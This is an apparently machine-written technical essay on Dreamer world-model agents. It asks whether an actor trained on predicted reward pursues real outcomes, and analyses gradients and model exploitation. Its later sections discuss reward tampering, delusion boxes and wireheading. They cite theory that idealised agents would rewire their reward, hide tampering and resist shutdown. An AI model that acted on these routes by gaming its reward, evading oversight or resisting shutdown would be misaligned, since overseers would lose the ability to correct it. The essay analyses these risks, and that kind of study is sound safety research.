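# Whether an actor trained in imagination comes to seek predicted reward or real outcomes

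## How an actor is trained in imagination, and three senses of seeking predicted reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation and picks an action. Its environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot, then returns a new observation and a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onward. Most algorithms discount this sum by multiplying a reward k steps away by γᵏ, where γ is a little below 1. *Transformers Are Sample-Efficient World Models* (Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret, 2022) gives the standard objective, which is to find a policy whose actions maximise the expected discounted sum of rewards.

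Learning by trial and error takes a lot of experience. Micheli and colleagues mention agents that needed months of play to learn Atari games and thousands of years to learn the strategy game Dota 2. Engineers can speed up some simulators, but they can hardly speed up a real robot. An agent can instead learn a model of the environment from limited experience and then practise inside the model, an idea that goes back at least to Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture of 1990. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) defines the purest form of this, in which a learned dynamics model generates the practice runs, a learned reward model scores them, and the policy update itself never uses the real environment.

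The best-known agents of this kind are the Dreamer family. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first version, and *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) introduced the second. DreamerV3 first appeared in a preprint, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023). The *Nature* paper, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), reported results on more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4.

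The network that chooses Dreamer's actions trains on another network's prediction of reward, never directly on the reward that the environment gives. Whether it comes to pursue what the model predicts is rewarding or what is actually rewarding depends on what "pursue" means, and the possible meanings are hard to tell apart without knowing how the training works.

### The training loop

A Dreamer agent has three parts. The world model is a learned network that predicts how a compressed description of the situation, the latent state, changes after each action. The actor uses the latent state to choose an action, and the critic uses it to estimate future reward. The most important part of the world model here is the reward head, which predicts the reward the environment would give from a latent state.

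DreamerV1 starts by playing five episodes with random actions and storing every observation, action and reward in a dataset. It then alternates between 100 rounds of training and one new episode, which the current actor plays with some random noise added to its actions so that it keeps trying new things.

Each round of training begins with the world model. DreamerV1 draws 50 stored sequences, each 50 steps long, and an encoder turns them into latent states, using the current image and what the network carries over from earlier steps. From each latent state the world model has to reconstruct the image and predict the reward. It also has to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action, without looking at the next image. For the reward head, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

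loss = −ln p(rₜ | sₜ)

where rₜ is the reward in the record, sₜ is the latent state, and p is the probability that the reward head gives to that reward. In DreamerV2 p is a bell curve of fixed width, so the loss comes down to half the squared difference between predicted and recorded reward, plus a constant. DreamerV3 has the head spread its probability over a set of exponentially spaced values instead, because rewards in different tasks can differ by orders of magnitude.

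The reward head is trained by ordinary supervised learning. Its loss depends only on how accurately it predicts the recorded rewards, so training does not push it to overestimate. Hafner and colleagues also hold the DreamerV2 world model fixed while the actor and critic learn, so the actor cannot improve its score by changing the reward head. It can only choose actions that lead to latent states for which the head already predicts high reward.

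An imagined rollout starts from a latent state of replayed experience. The actor picks an action, the world model predicts the next latent state, the reward head predicts the reward, and the cycle repeats. This produces a sequence of latent states, actions and predicted rewards, without images or contact with the environment. DreamerV2 runs 2,500 of these rollouts in parallel. Over a full training run on an Atari game, it learned from 468 billion imagined states, compared with 50 million real inputs, a ratio of roughly 10,000 to one.

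The imagined rollouts are short. DreamerV1 uses rollouts of 15 steps on its robot-control tasks and 10 on games, DreamerV2 uses 15, and DreamerV3 uses sequences of 16 states, or 15 transitions. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023), which builds on DreamerV2, explains that rollouts are kept short because small errors in the model compound from step to step, and long rollouts would damage the policy.

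Fifteen steps is not far. A Minecraft episode can last 36,000. The critic fills in the rest, and the λ-return is the formula that joins its estimates to the predicted rewards. In the compact notation of the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), with DreamerV3's continuation term added, it reads

Rₜ = r̂ₜ + γ ĉₜ [ (1 − λ) v(sₜ₊₁) + λ Rₜ₊₁ ]

Here r̂ₜ is the predicted reward, ĉₜ is the world model's prediction of whether the episode continues, and v is the critic's estimate. The rollout ends at the last imagined state, so R there equals v. The number λ sets how much weight goes to estimates that use more of the rollout before adding the critic's estimate. When λ is 0, the target is one predicted reward plus the critic's estimate for the next state, and when λ is 1, it is every predicted reward up to the horizon plus the critic's estimate for the last state. Dreamer uses 0.95, which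 over 15 steps gives a little under half the weight to the estimate that uses the whole rollout.

The critic trains to match these λ-returns, which already contain its own later estimates. It therefore has a large say. DreamerV3 sets γ to 0.997, and if an agent earned the same reward at every step for ever, the first 15 steps would make up only about 4 per cent of the discounted total. The other 96 per cent would have to come from the critic. (That is the share of the total, and the share of what the actor learns from can be quite different, since the actor learns from differences between actions.)

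Training adjusts the actor to increase the λ-returns of its imagined rollouts, and DreamerV2 and DreamerV3 add a small bonus for keeping its choices varied. DreamerV1 uses calculus to work out how a slight change in an action would change the predicted rewards that follow. *Introducing Dreamer* (Hafner, 2020), a plain-language account of this first version, describes the process as refining the actor in whatever direction increases the rewards most, and these are the predicted rewards. DreamerV3 instead makes an imagined action more likely when the λ-return after it is higher than the critic's estimate, and less likely when it is lower.

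The actor then returns to the environment, where it chooses actions based on latent states that the encoder computes from real observations. DreamerV3 samples each action from the actor and takes it without planning. It then adds the new experience to the dataset and repeats the loop.

### How real reward reaches the actor

In the first two versions of Dreamer, the environment's reward can teach the actor what to aim for by only one route. The reward goes into the dataset, which trains the reward head. The reward head then scores the imagined rollouts, and those scores train the critic and the actor. Micheli and colleagues' agent, IRIS, follows the same plan, but it has a different kind of world model and its policy takes reconstructed images as input rather than latent states. Real experience trains only the world model.

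In *Dream to Control*, Hafner and colleagues write p for distributions that generate samples in the real environment and q for their learned approximations. They state the agent's goal as maximizing the expected sum of rewards under p, but the training objective as maximizing the expected sum of discounted, imagined rewards under q. The training objective is a stand-in for the goal, and a good one wherever q is close to p.

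DreamerV3's critic also learns directly from real rewards, which accounts of the algorithm often omit. Hafner and colleagues train the critic on imagined rollouts with weight 1 and on replayed real trajectories with weight 0.3. For the replayed trajectories, they compute λ-returns from the rewards the environment gave, and take the value estimates from imagined returns that start at the same states. They added this to improve the critic where rewards are hard to predict. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots and other embodied systems, also notes that real trajectories supply critic targets in DreamerV3. The actor still learns only from imagined rollouts, but its target includes the critic's estimates, so real rewards also influence it through the critic, without passing through the reward head.

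Reward also affects what the actor perceives. The reward-prediction loss backpropagates into the encoder and trains it to keep information that helps predict reward. The actor takes the same latent state as input, so it can use that information. Hafner and colleagues tested how much this matters in DreamerV2 by blocking the reward loss from shaping the latent state. Across 55 Atari games, scores rose on 15, fell on 22 and stayed about level on 18, and the differences were small. When they blocked the image-reconstruction loss instead, scores fell on 51. Earlier, DreamerV1 had shown that a latent state shaped by reward prediction alone was not enough to learn the tasks. For DreamerV3, Hafner and colleagues again found that performance depends mostly on reconstruction.

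A latent state is informative about reward, then, mainly because it is informative about the scene. The actor has access to that information regardless of where it came from. The latent state must contain whatever the reward head uses to make its prediction, because the head has no other input. In DreamerV3 the head has one hidden layer and the actor has three, so the actor could in principle compute something close to the predicted reward. The design alone doesn't show whether any trained actor does so. The predicted reward is used in the actor's loss but is not part of the actor's input.

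The reward head is another weak point. It normally learns on latent states that the encoder computed using a real image, but during imagination it has to score latent states that the world model predicted without one. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Perception into Imagination*, tried to close this gap in an agent based on DreamerV3. They ran the world model forward for 15 steps on recorded actions, without showing it the recorded images, and trained the reward head to predict the recorded rewards from the imagined states. By itself, this extra training raised return by 2.74 in one maze environment, made no clear difference in a second, and lowered return by 4.39 in a third, larger maze.

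Giving the reward head an explicit memory of where targets lay helped much more in the two mazes of the second environment family, Memory Maze. The results also show that a reward head can err by missing reward that is there, as well as by predicting reward that is not. In the smaller maze, the reward head without that memory, even with the extra training, anticipated reward far less at targets that had gone out of view than at visible ones, scoring 0.154 against 0.482 on the measure that Li and colleagues use. With the memory, the scores were 0.587 and 0.679 respectively.

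### Outcome, signal and prediction

"Reward" can mean the outcome the designer wants, the signal the environment emits, or the reward head's prediction of that signal. In Dreamer's Minecraft task, all three are present and differ from one another.

The intended outcome is that the agent gets a diamond, and the signal is a schedule of rewards. Hafner and colleagues give the agent +1 the first time in an episode that it obtains each of 12 items, from a log to an iron pickaxe to the diamond itself, so a second diamond earns nothing. The agent also gains 0.01 for each heart of health it regains and loses 0.01 for each heart it loses. The designers expected an agent that scored well on this schedule to find diamonds, and it did in every training run. But they had to make the signal match the outcome. The version of the environment they inherited ended the episode when the agent broke the diamond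 ore, often before the diamond had reached its inventory, so they removed that rule to keep the agent from missing the final reward.

Predicted reward is a step further from the real outcome than the reward signal is. At the start of training, the reward head has not been trained, and its random weights can produce large predicted rewards. These predictions correspond to no diamond and no reward signal, but they still enter the actor's training target. Hafner and colleagues noticed that they could delay the onset of learning. They therefore set the output weights of the reward head and the critic to zero at the start, so that the agent does not "hallucinate rewards and values at initialization".

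Later in training, the predicted reward usually tracks the reward signal well. Micheli and colleagues show imagined games of Breakout in which their world model predicts a positive reward just when the ball breaks a brick, and then removes the brick. Here, an agent that pursues broken bricks, one that pursues points and one that pursues predicted points would all play the same way, so we could tell them apart only in a situation where the three goals diverge.

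The two gaps need different fixes. Even a perfect world model will not fix a mismatch between the signal and the outcome, and agents that train directly on real reward have the same problem. A mismatch between the prediction and the signal occurs only in agents that learn from a model, and better data or a better model can reduce it. To describe this second gap, Timor and colleagues write J(π, M) for the return of a policy π in the real environment M, and J(π, M̂) for its return in the learned model M̂. The real and predicted returns can differ because the model gets either the reward or the dynamics wrong, so an accurate reward head is of little use if the imagined rollout could never happen.

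### Three senses of seeking predicted reward

The claim that a Dreamer actor "seeks predicted reward" can mean three things, some of them much stronger than others.

In the weakest sense, the objective sense, an actor seeks predicted reward if training adjusts it to raise predicted return. This is true by construction because it describes the loss function. In DreamerV3, the prediction includes a critic that has learned partly from real rewards, but training still adjusts the actor to raise an estimate that the agent's own networks produce. Replacing the reward head with a frozen one that predicts high reward for falling over, without changing the environment, would demonstrate this. A DreamerV1 or DreamerV2 actor would train towards falling over, whatever rewards the environment gave. In DreamerV3, the real rewards reaching the critic would somewhat counteract this.

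The objective sense alone is little help in predicting what the finished actor will do. If the model were exact, raising predicted return would be the same as raising real return.

In the stronger, behavioural sense, an actor seeks predicted reward if it heads for what the model overrates where model and world disagree. The symptom would be a policy with a high predicted return, J(π, M̂), and a low real return, J(π, M). Researchers call this model exploitation, and *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes it as a general challenge for agents that learn from a model. To check for it, one can run the policy outside the model and compare the two returns. *Dream-MPC* reports such a comparison for a task in which a simulated two-link arm has to swing itself upright, with three training runs and ten test episodes for each. The differences were quite small, which suggests that the policy was not exploiting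 the model. But that agent also replans at every step, which can compensate for errors in the model. *Physical AI* distinguishes planning, which uses a prediction to choose the next action, from learning in imagination, which passes prediction errors into the policy and the critic through their updates.

A small gap between the returns is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the model may have been accurate everywhere the policy went, leaving nothing to exploit. A better test would be to find or create a region where the reward head predicts too much reward, and count how often the actor goes there compared with an agent trained on real reward in the same environment. If the behavioural sense holds, the actor should visit that region more often the longer it trains against an unchanged model.

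Whether the actor comes to seek predicted reward is an open question because acting on a wrong prediction can lead to its correction. Suppose the reward head overrates some corner of a maze. The actor learns in imagination to go there, then goes there in the real environment and receives no reward. That result enters the dataset, and the next round of training lowers the prediction. An agent that keeps collecting experience will tend to correct the overestimates it acts on, so it may pursue them only briefly. Underestimates can last longer, because the actor has no reason to visit an underrated corner and may only reach it through random exploration. An agent that learns from a fixed set of recordings can't correct either kind of error this way.

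The motivational sense is the strongest. An actor seeks predicted reward in this sense if it would choose a high prediction over the predicted outcome, assuming it could tell the two apart. This sense is closest to wireheading, in which an agent secures its reward signal directly instead of doing what its designers meant the signal to encourage.

Dreamer's actor does not consult the reward head when it acts, so removing the head from a DreamerV3 agent after training would not change its behaviour. An actor with this motivation would therefore need to form its own internal estimate of the reward the model will predict, using the latent state, and choose actions based on that estimate. The latent state probably holds enough information for this. It is much less clear whether training would ever produce such an actor, when pursuing diamonds or bricks would earn the same score.

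Testing whether an actor seeks the prediction itself would require a case where prediction and outcome differ, the latent state reflects the difference, and training has not already settled the choice. Suppose someone adds a painted panel to Minecraft that makes the reward head respond as if the agent had just picked up a diamond, and puts it within reach of a real diamond. An actor that walks up to the panel might have mistaken it for a diamond, in which case it should stop approaching the panel once its latent state distinguishes the two. It might also have learned a habit from thousands of imagined rollouts in which the panel received a high score. The actor would appear to seek the prediction itself only if it chose the panel on first encountering it, with the difference clear in its latent state, and also raised the prediction in other, unrelated ways.

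## What the training gradients reinforce in the actor

Training adjusts a Dreamer actor's weights in small steps. At each step, the algorithm estimates how much a slight change in each weight would change the predicted return. These estimates form the gradient, and the algorithm uses them to shift the weights in the direction that raises the predicted return. If an actor comes to seek predicted reward, in either the behavioural or the motivational sense, these steps will have produced that tendency.

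DreamerV1 estimates the actor's gradient with a pathwise update, which differentiates through the world model. DreamerV3 uses a score-function update, which only samples from the model, and DreamerV2's actor loss can include both. Hafner and colleagues found the score-function update substantially better on Atari games and the pathwise update substantially better on continuous control, where actions are quantities such as the force at a joint.

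### The pathwise update

Calculus cannot differentiate a random draw, and the actor picks its actions at random from a distribution. DreamerV1 gets round this by drawing the randomness separately. The actor outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, the algorithm draws a number ε from a standard bell curve, and the action is

a = tanh( μ(s) + σ(s) ε )

where tanh squashes the result to between −1 and 1. Once ε is fixed, the action depends smoothly on the actor's weights, θ. The next imagined state s′ depends smoothly on the action, and the predicted reward depends smoothly on that state, because every link is a neural network. Write G(s′) for the predicted return from s′ onward. The chain rule then gives

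dG/dθ = (dG/ds′) × (∂s′/∂a) × (∂a/∂θ)

From right to left, the factors describe how a change in the weights shifts the action, how the action shifts the imagined state, and how that state shifts the score. The leftmost factor is the slope of the reward head's and critic's outputs around s′.

Over several steps the slopes multiply. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Reparameterization Policy Gradient Methods*, write out the recursion. For a reward head that reads only the state, and leaving out a scaling constant and the averaging over noise, it becomes

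dGₜ/dsₜ = ∂r̂/∂sₜ + γ (dGₜ₊₁/dsₜ₊₁) × [ ∂f̂/∂sₜ + (∂f̂/∂aₜ)(∂π/∂sₜ) ]

Here f̂ is the world model's prediction of the next state and π is the actor. The bracket has two terms because an imagined state affects the next one both directly and through the action the actor takes in it. At the end of the rollout, the critic's slope replaces the terms for all later steps.

So the actor learns from the slopes of the reward head's output. Raising that output by 100 in every state would change neither the slopes nor the update, as long as all rollouts have the same length. But the reward head trains only to match recorded rewards, and nothing checks its slopes. *Gradient Information Matters in Policy Optimization by Back-propagating through Model* describes the same problem in learned models generally, where model learning ignores errors in the gradient and so doesn't guarantee that the gradient is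 accurate.

A reward head can predict reward accurately and still get its slope very wrong. Suppose the real reward at position x is x, and the reward head predicts x + 0.01 sin(1000x). The prediction is never off by more than 0.01, but its slope varies between −9 and 11, while the real slope is always 1. Trained networks are usually much smoother. But *On-Policy Model Errors in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an example in which even negligible errors in the dynamics can give the estimated gradient the wrong sign, which moves the policy in the wrong direction. The sign matters more than the size here because modern optimisers rescale the gradient.

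Long rollouts make the pathwise gradient less reliable. Zhang and colleagues show that their bounds on its bias and variance grow as powers of the model's and policy's steepness, with exponents that increase with the number of imagined steps. When they forced the learned model to be smoother, performance improved, even where the smoothing made the gradient more biased.

### The score-function update

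The score-function update, also known as REINFORCE, needs no slopes from the model. Suppose the actor chooses among a handful of actions, with probability π(a|s) for each, and G(a) is the predicted return after action a. The expected predicted return is the sum of π(a|s) G(a) over the actions. Only the probabilities depend on the actor's weights, and the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of ln π, so

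∇J = E[ G(a) ∇ ln π(a|s) ]

This gradient is an average over the actor's own choices, so the algorithm can estimate it by sampling. The algorithm can also subtract the critic's estimate v(s) from G(a) without changing the average, because the action probabilities always sum to one, so their gradients sum to zero and any term that is the same for every action cancels. The difference, G(a) − v(s), is the advantage, and the update raises or lowers an action's probability in proportion to it.

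In DreamerV3, Hafner and colleagues put a stop-gradient around the advantage, so the software treats it as a constant and no derivative passes through the reward head or the world model. They also divide the advantage by the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns whenever that range is larger than 1. The actor therefore gets a single number for each imagined action. The ripple in the made-up reward head above would hardly affect this update, since it changes each score by at most 0.01.

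Dreamer 4 goes further and uses only the sign of the advantage, averaging separately over imagined states with positive and negative advantages. An action that looks slightly better therefore counts as much as one that looks far better. A large overestimate has no more effect than a small one, but even a small one can reinforce a worse action if it makes that action look like the better choice.

### Why both updates favour overrated states

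Call the reward head's error b, so that the predicted reward is r̂ = r + b. Returns are sums of rewards, so the gradient splits the same way:

gradient of predicted return = gradient of real return + gradient of expected total error

Timor and colleagues prove this for the score-function update, using rollouts that follow the real dynamics so that the reward head is the only source of error. The same reasoning applies to the pathwise update if everything is smooth. The last term pushes the actor towards states where b is high. Neither update can separate b from r, because the actor's target contains only their sum.

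"Overrated" here means overrated compared with the alternatives. If the reward head predicts 5 too much everywhere, the error doesn't push the actor in any direction over rollouts of a fixed length. But if it predicts 0.1 too much in one corner of a maze and is right elsewhere, the error pushes the actor towards that corner from every state where it could move either towards the corner or away from it. The real reward outweighs this push if it falls steeply enough towards the corner.

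More imagined rollouts do not average out the error when a reward head consistently overrates a state, because even 2,500 rollouts through that state would all repeat the same mistake. Timor and colleagues show that averaging would work if the errors were random noise, drawn afresh each time with a mean of zero. Such noise leaves the gradient right on average and only adds variance, which shrinks as the number of rollouts grows. In their formula for the squared error of the gradient, one term shrinks with the number of rollouts, while the other, the squared gradient of the total error, does not change.

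Hafner and colleagues, like most of the literature, call REINFORCE gradients "unbiased". Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* that this means unbiased for the objective inside the simulation. In Dreamer that objective is predicted return, so an unbiased estimate of its gradient will train the actor toward outcomes whose return the model overestimates.

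### An actor that runs off the end of its data

In a simple task that shows the problem, the agent picks a number a between 0 and 1 and moves to position x = a, where the episode ends. The real reward is x up to 0.6 and zero beyond. All the recorded data come from positions up to 0.6, and the reward head has learned r̂(x) = x. This function fits every record exactly, but it also predicts rewards between 0.6 and 1 for positions beyond 0.6, which the agent has never visited.

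Suppose the actor is a single adjustable number m, and each action is m plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. In the pathwise update, the slope of the reward head is 1, and both the position and the action move one for one with m, so the gradient is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. In the score-function update, an action 0.1 above m has an advantage of 0.1 and becomes more likely, while an action 0.1 below m has an advantage of −0.1 and becomes less likely. The average gradient is the variance of the actions divided by itself, which is 1 (ignoring the limits at 0 and 1), the same as the pathwise gradient.

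Starting from 0.3 and moving 0.05 per update, the actor goes through these stages:

| Updates | m | Predicted reward at m | Real reward at m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Training on predictions improves real reward for the first six updates. At the seventh, real reward starts to fall, but the gradient does not change. The actor moves past the best available outcome and ends at a = 1, where the predicted reward is 1 and the real reward is 0.

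A perfect reward head would fix the score-function actor but not the pathwise one. Some of the score-function actor's sampled actions would land beyond 0.6 and score zero, so it would settle at about m = 0.46, which leaves a margin for its own randomness. The pathwise actor would still move past 0.6, because the average slope of the true reward is never negative. The slope is 1 below 0.6 and 0 above it, and samples almost never hit the single point where the reward drops. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) proves that pathwise gradients can be biased at such jumps, while score-function gradients stay unbiased. In one of its examples, a ball has to hit a pivoting bar and transfer as much angular momentum as possible. Following the exact gradient makes the ball miss the bar entirely, whereas random samples would reveal the misses.

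A neural reward head would have a steep slope instead of a jump, but Suh and colleagues show that the gradient estimate can still be wrong. A small batch of samples usually misses the steep part, which makes the wrong estimate look reliable. However, Onoda and colleagues got strong results on standard simulated robot tasks by controlling only the gradient's variance, without checking for jumps, and concluded that this kind of bias played a minimal role there. No choice of estimator solves the separate problem of the overrated region beyond the data.

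### What one real visit changes

The actor then returns to the environment, moves to x = 1 and receives zero reward. That reward affects the actor only after the reward head has trained on it, and how much the gradient then changes depends on how the head interpolates between 0.6 and 1.

Suppose the earlier records are at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.6. If the head joins neighbouring records with straight lines, then after one visit to x = 1 its prediction falls from 0.6 at x = 0.6 to 0 at x = 1. The slope at x = 1 is −1.5, so the actor moves back until it hovers around 0.6, which fixes most of the problem.

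If the head fits smooth curves, its predicted reward might keep rising a little past 0.6 before it falls. Suppose the prediction follows a parabola that has a slope of 1 at x = 0.6 and reaches zero at x = 1. It then peaks at x = 0.68, at a value of 0.64. The retrained actor goes there and again gets no reward. If the new prediction follows a parabola with the same slope at 0.6 that reaches zero at x = 0.68, the peak moves to about 0.605. Over the three visits, the predicted reward falls from 1 to 0.64 to 0.602, while the real reward is zero each time. In practice, random variation in the actions would scatter the visits on both sides of the edge, so the actor would find it sooner.

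A reward head limited to a straight line through the origin would do worst. Its best-fitting slope after the visit is about 0.48, still positive, so the actor stays at x = 1. Further visits would reduce the slope but never make it negative. Dreamer's reward heads are flexible networks and should behave more like the curves, but a single zero among many thousands of records may have little effect on the fit until the actor has collected several more.

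*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of video models, notes that a fixed simulator fails most often on states that a changed policy visits. It describes World-VLA-Loop, a system for robot policies, which therefore feeds the updated policy's rollouts back into its world model.

Dreamer 4 learns Minecraft from recordings alone, without such visits, but it restrains the actor in another way. Before imagination training, the policy learns to imitate the recorded actions. The loss then penalises the actor for straying from a frozen copy of that policy. In the example, the recorded actions stop at 0.6, and the penalty would grow as the actor put more probability on actions beyond that. This keeps the actor closer to the region where the reward head has data, though high enough predicted rewards could still outweigh the penalty.

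### Why no update rewards corrupting the predictor

The actor discussed so far reaches states that the reward head overrates. Corrupting the head itself, so that it predicts high reward for any state, would be a different behavior, and neither update reinforces it.

The actor update uses the gradient of predicted return with respect to the actor's weights θ, while the reward head's weights φ stay fixed. An action could earn credit by corrupting the head only if it changed φ and the altered φ then affected a later predicted reward. This can't happen in an imagined rollout, because the action changes the imagined state and the head scores that state using the same φ at every step.

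A robot might be able to walk to a keyboard and rewrite its reward head to output 1,000 for everything. In an imagined rollout, the world model predicts the scene at the keyboard, and the current reward head scores that scene as it would any other. The rewritten head's 1,000 isn't used, so the predicted reward is probably low if typing at a keyboard has never earned reward.

The robot might still rewrite the reward head by accident. If the head then predicts the same high reward for every state, its slope is zero. Once the critic has caught up, the advantages that come from the head are zero too, so the actor learns nothing from the change. Training on recorded rewards also pulls the head's predictions back down. An accident that raised predictions only for scenes near the keyboard would be more troublesome, because later updates would use the altered head and push the actor towards the keyboard.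 That push could last until the recorded rewards corrected the head, but no update before the accident would have favoured causing it.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) analyses a close parallel in agent theory, current-reward-function agents, which judge simulated futures by the reward function they have now. Such an agent gains nothing by tampering with its future reward function, but it may have a reason to protect the present one if it takes into account that its later actions will follow whatever function is then in place. Dreamer's imagined rollouts contain no retraining, and the current actor picks every action in them, so the updates don't reinforce shielding the reward head from correction either.

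After training, the actor depends even less on the reward head, because the frozen actor acts without using it. If someone replaced the head in the example with one that predicts 1 − x, the actor would still move to x = 1. If training then resumed, the gradient would be −1 and the actor would learn to move to x = 0. An agent that plans with its reward head at every step would switch to x = 0 immediately, without further training.

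### Where the argument stops holding

The argument covers the predictor's weights but not the reward signal, which an agent trained in imagination could still learn to tamper with. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* mentions a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular moves. A capable agent could use it to set its own score. If a Dreamer agent happened to make those moves, the high score would go into the dataset as a real reward. The reward head would learn to predict that score correctly, and both updates would reinforce the moves.

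It also matters that the designers hold the reward head fixed. Suppose the pathwise update could adjust a constant c that the head in the example adds to its output. The gradient with respect to c is always 1, so training would raise c from the first update and without limit. Predicted reward would rise with it while the agent's behaviour stayed the same, which would be a plain case of corrupting the predictor. DreamerV3's stop-gradient prevents this too. In Dreamer 4, the policy and reward heads share a large network, which Hafner and colleagues freeze during imagination training. They report that training the whole network brings small additional benefits, but that the reward loss then has to stay on to preserve the reward head's function. Without that loss, changes that improve the policy could make the reward predictions less accurate as a side effect, though score-function updates would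 not be directed at raising those predictions.

Freezing the actor doesn't fully cut it off from the reward head. If the world model kept training with a changed head, the reward loss could shift the latent states, and the same actor weights would then produce different actions. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) avoids this by using the task reward to train a detached reward predictor and a task actor and critic, while keeping that reward's gradients out of the world model.

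The case is harder if the world model comes to represent the agent's own hardware. The robot's camera might record the computer that runs its reward head, and its recordings might include episodes in which someone edited the program. The latent state could then encode that the head has new weights. This would break the separation between reward function and state on which the theory relies. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the reward function cannot affect the state, and that rewards depend only on the state, not on the reward function's later parameters. It notes that such assumptions may not fully hold in many contexts.

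Even then, the gradient would push the actor towards tampering only if the head predicted high reward for the scene after the edit. The head trains on rewards from the environment, which editing the head does not change, so a head trained on recordings made after an edit would predict ordinary rewards for that scene. The prediction would be high if the same computer also produced the reward signal and the edit raised the recorded rewards too. It could also be high because the head extrapolated badly, as at x = 1. In both cases the actor would learn to tamper because the present head predicted high reward, just as it learns to seek any other state whose reward the head overestimates.

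The last limit is that training might build something like a copy of the reward head inside the actor, because features that predict reward help the actor choose actions that score well. The copy would be in the actor's weights, so editing the original would not change it. An actor that used such a copy to choose actions could still learn to give it inputs that it overrates, for example by holding a picture of a diamond in front of the camera. If the world model predicted the resulting latent state and the reward head overrated it, the gradient would reinforce this behavior like any other action with a high predicted return, without any edit to the reward head.

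Such an actor and one that seeks diamonds would get the same updates as long as they chose the same actions, so the gradient argument cannot show which one training produces.

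## Delusion boxes and wireheading in the theory of idealised agents

Agent theory assumes a goal and an agent as intelligent as the mathematics allows, then works out what that agent would do if it could interfere with its own inputs. The answer depends mostly on what the goal refers to. An agent whose goal is a high reward signal will tamper with the signal, while one whose goal is a state of the world, as its own model describes that state, usually has no reason to. A Dreamer actor fits neither case neatly, because its reward head scores modelled states but learns those scores from the reward signal.

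### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), start from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations, discards those that contradict its history, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. No computer could run it exactly. Ring and Orseau generalise it to an agent that values a history h at

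v(h) = w u(h) + maxₐ Σₒ ρ(o | h, a) v(h, a, o)

where u(h) is the utility of the history, w is a weight that depends on how far ahead the step lies, and ρ(o | h, a) is the probability that the agent gives to observation o after action a. The weak point is u(h). A history contains only actions and observations, so an agent that controls its observations also controls its utility.

The delusion box gives the agent control over its own observations. It sits between the world and the agent, and every observation passes through it. Each action has two parts, an ordinary action in the world and a program for the box. The program can turn any observation into any other, but at first the box changes nothing. Ring and Orseau use the box to represent any shortcut a capable agent might find in practice, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

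They give the box to four agents. The reward-maximising agent's utility is the reward contained in its latest observation, so it programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, restates the argument as two bounds. Let P be the probability that the agent gives to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box. Then

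value of using the box ≥ P

value of not using it ≤ P r̄ + (1 − P)

The bound for using the box counts nothing at all for the possibility that there is no box, and the bound for not using it assumes perfect reward in that case. Both assumptions favour honest behaviour. Even so, the agent must use the box once P is larger than P r̄ + 1 − P, which rearranges to

P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

With an ordinary average reward of 0.8, the threshold for P is 1/1.2, or about 0.83. At P = 0.9, using the box is worth at least 0.9 and not using it is worth at most 0.82. At P = 0.8, the bounds are 0.8 and 0.84, so they don't show which choice is better. An agent that ordinarily earns only 0.2 has a much lower threshold, 0.56, because it has more to gain from the box.

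The argument holds only if P gets that high. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough for this, and Hibbard notes that exploration can bring P arbitrarily close to 1. This assumption is harmless for an idealised agent, but researchers disagree about whether exploration would lead a real learner to wirehead.

The goal-seeking agent also uses the box. It gets utility once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves that utility. If faking the right observations takes 3 steps and actually reaching the goal takes 10, the argument implies that the agent will use the box once P exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1/128. The prediction-seeking agent gets utility for correctly predicting its next observation, so it programs the box to produce observations that are easy to predict.

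Only the knowledge-seeking agent makes little use of the delusion box. Its utility rises as it rules out programs that could be its environment, and observations it wrote itself don't help it rule out any programs for the world behind the box. Ring and Orseau make this argument for a version of the agent that already knows its true environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They call all four results "statements" with "arguments" because most are not full proofs.

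The reward-maximiser can use the delusion box to overwrite only its reward and leave the rest of its observation unchanged, whereas the goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace what they see. This difference matters once the agent can die. In a second set-up, the environment can rewrite the agent's program, and in the simplest case the only alternative program is a "simpleton" that always receives zero reward. With the box, the reward-maximiser gets a reward of 1 at every step as long as its own program survives, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to survive.

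*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) extends this reasoning to an agent that people could switch off. Such an agent would have reason to hide its tampering and prevent a shutdown, because discovery or shutdown would end its reward. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes a formal proposition that the optimal agent rewires its reward whenever it can, whatever it believes about the world. This result follows largely from the assumptions that the rewired reward is higher than every genuine one and that the agent maximises whatever signal it will receive.

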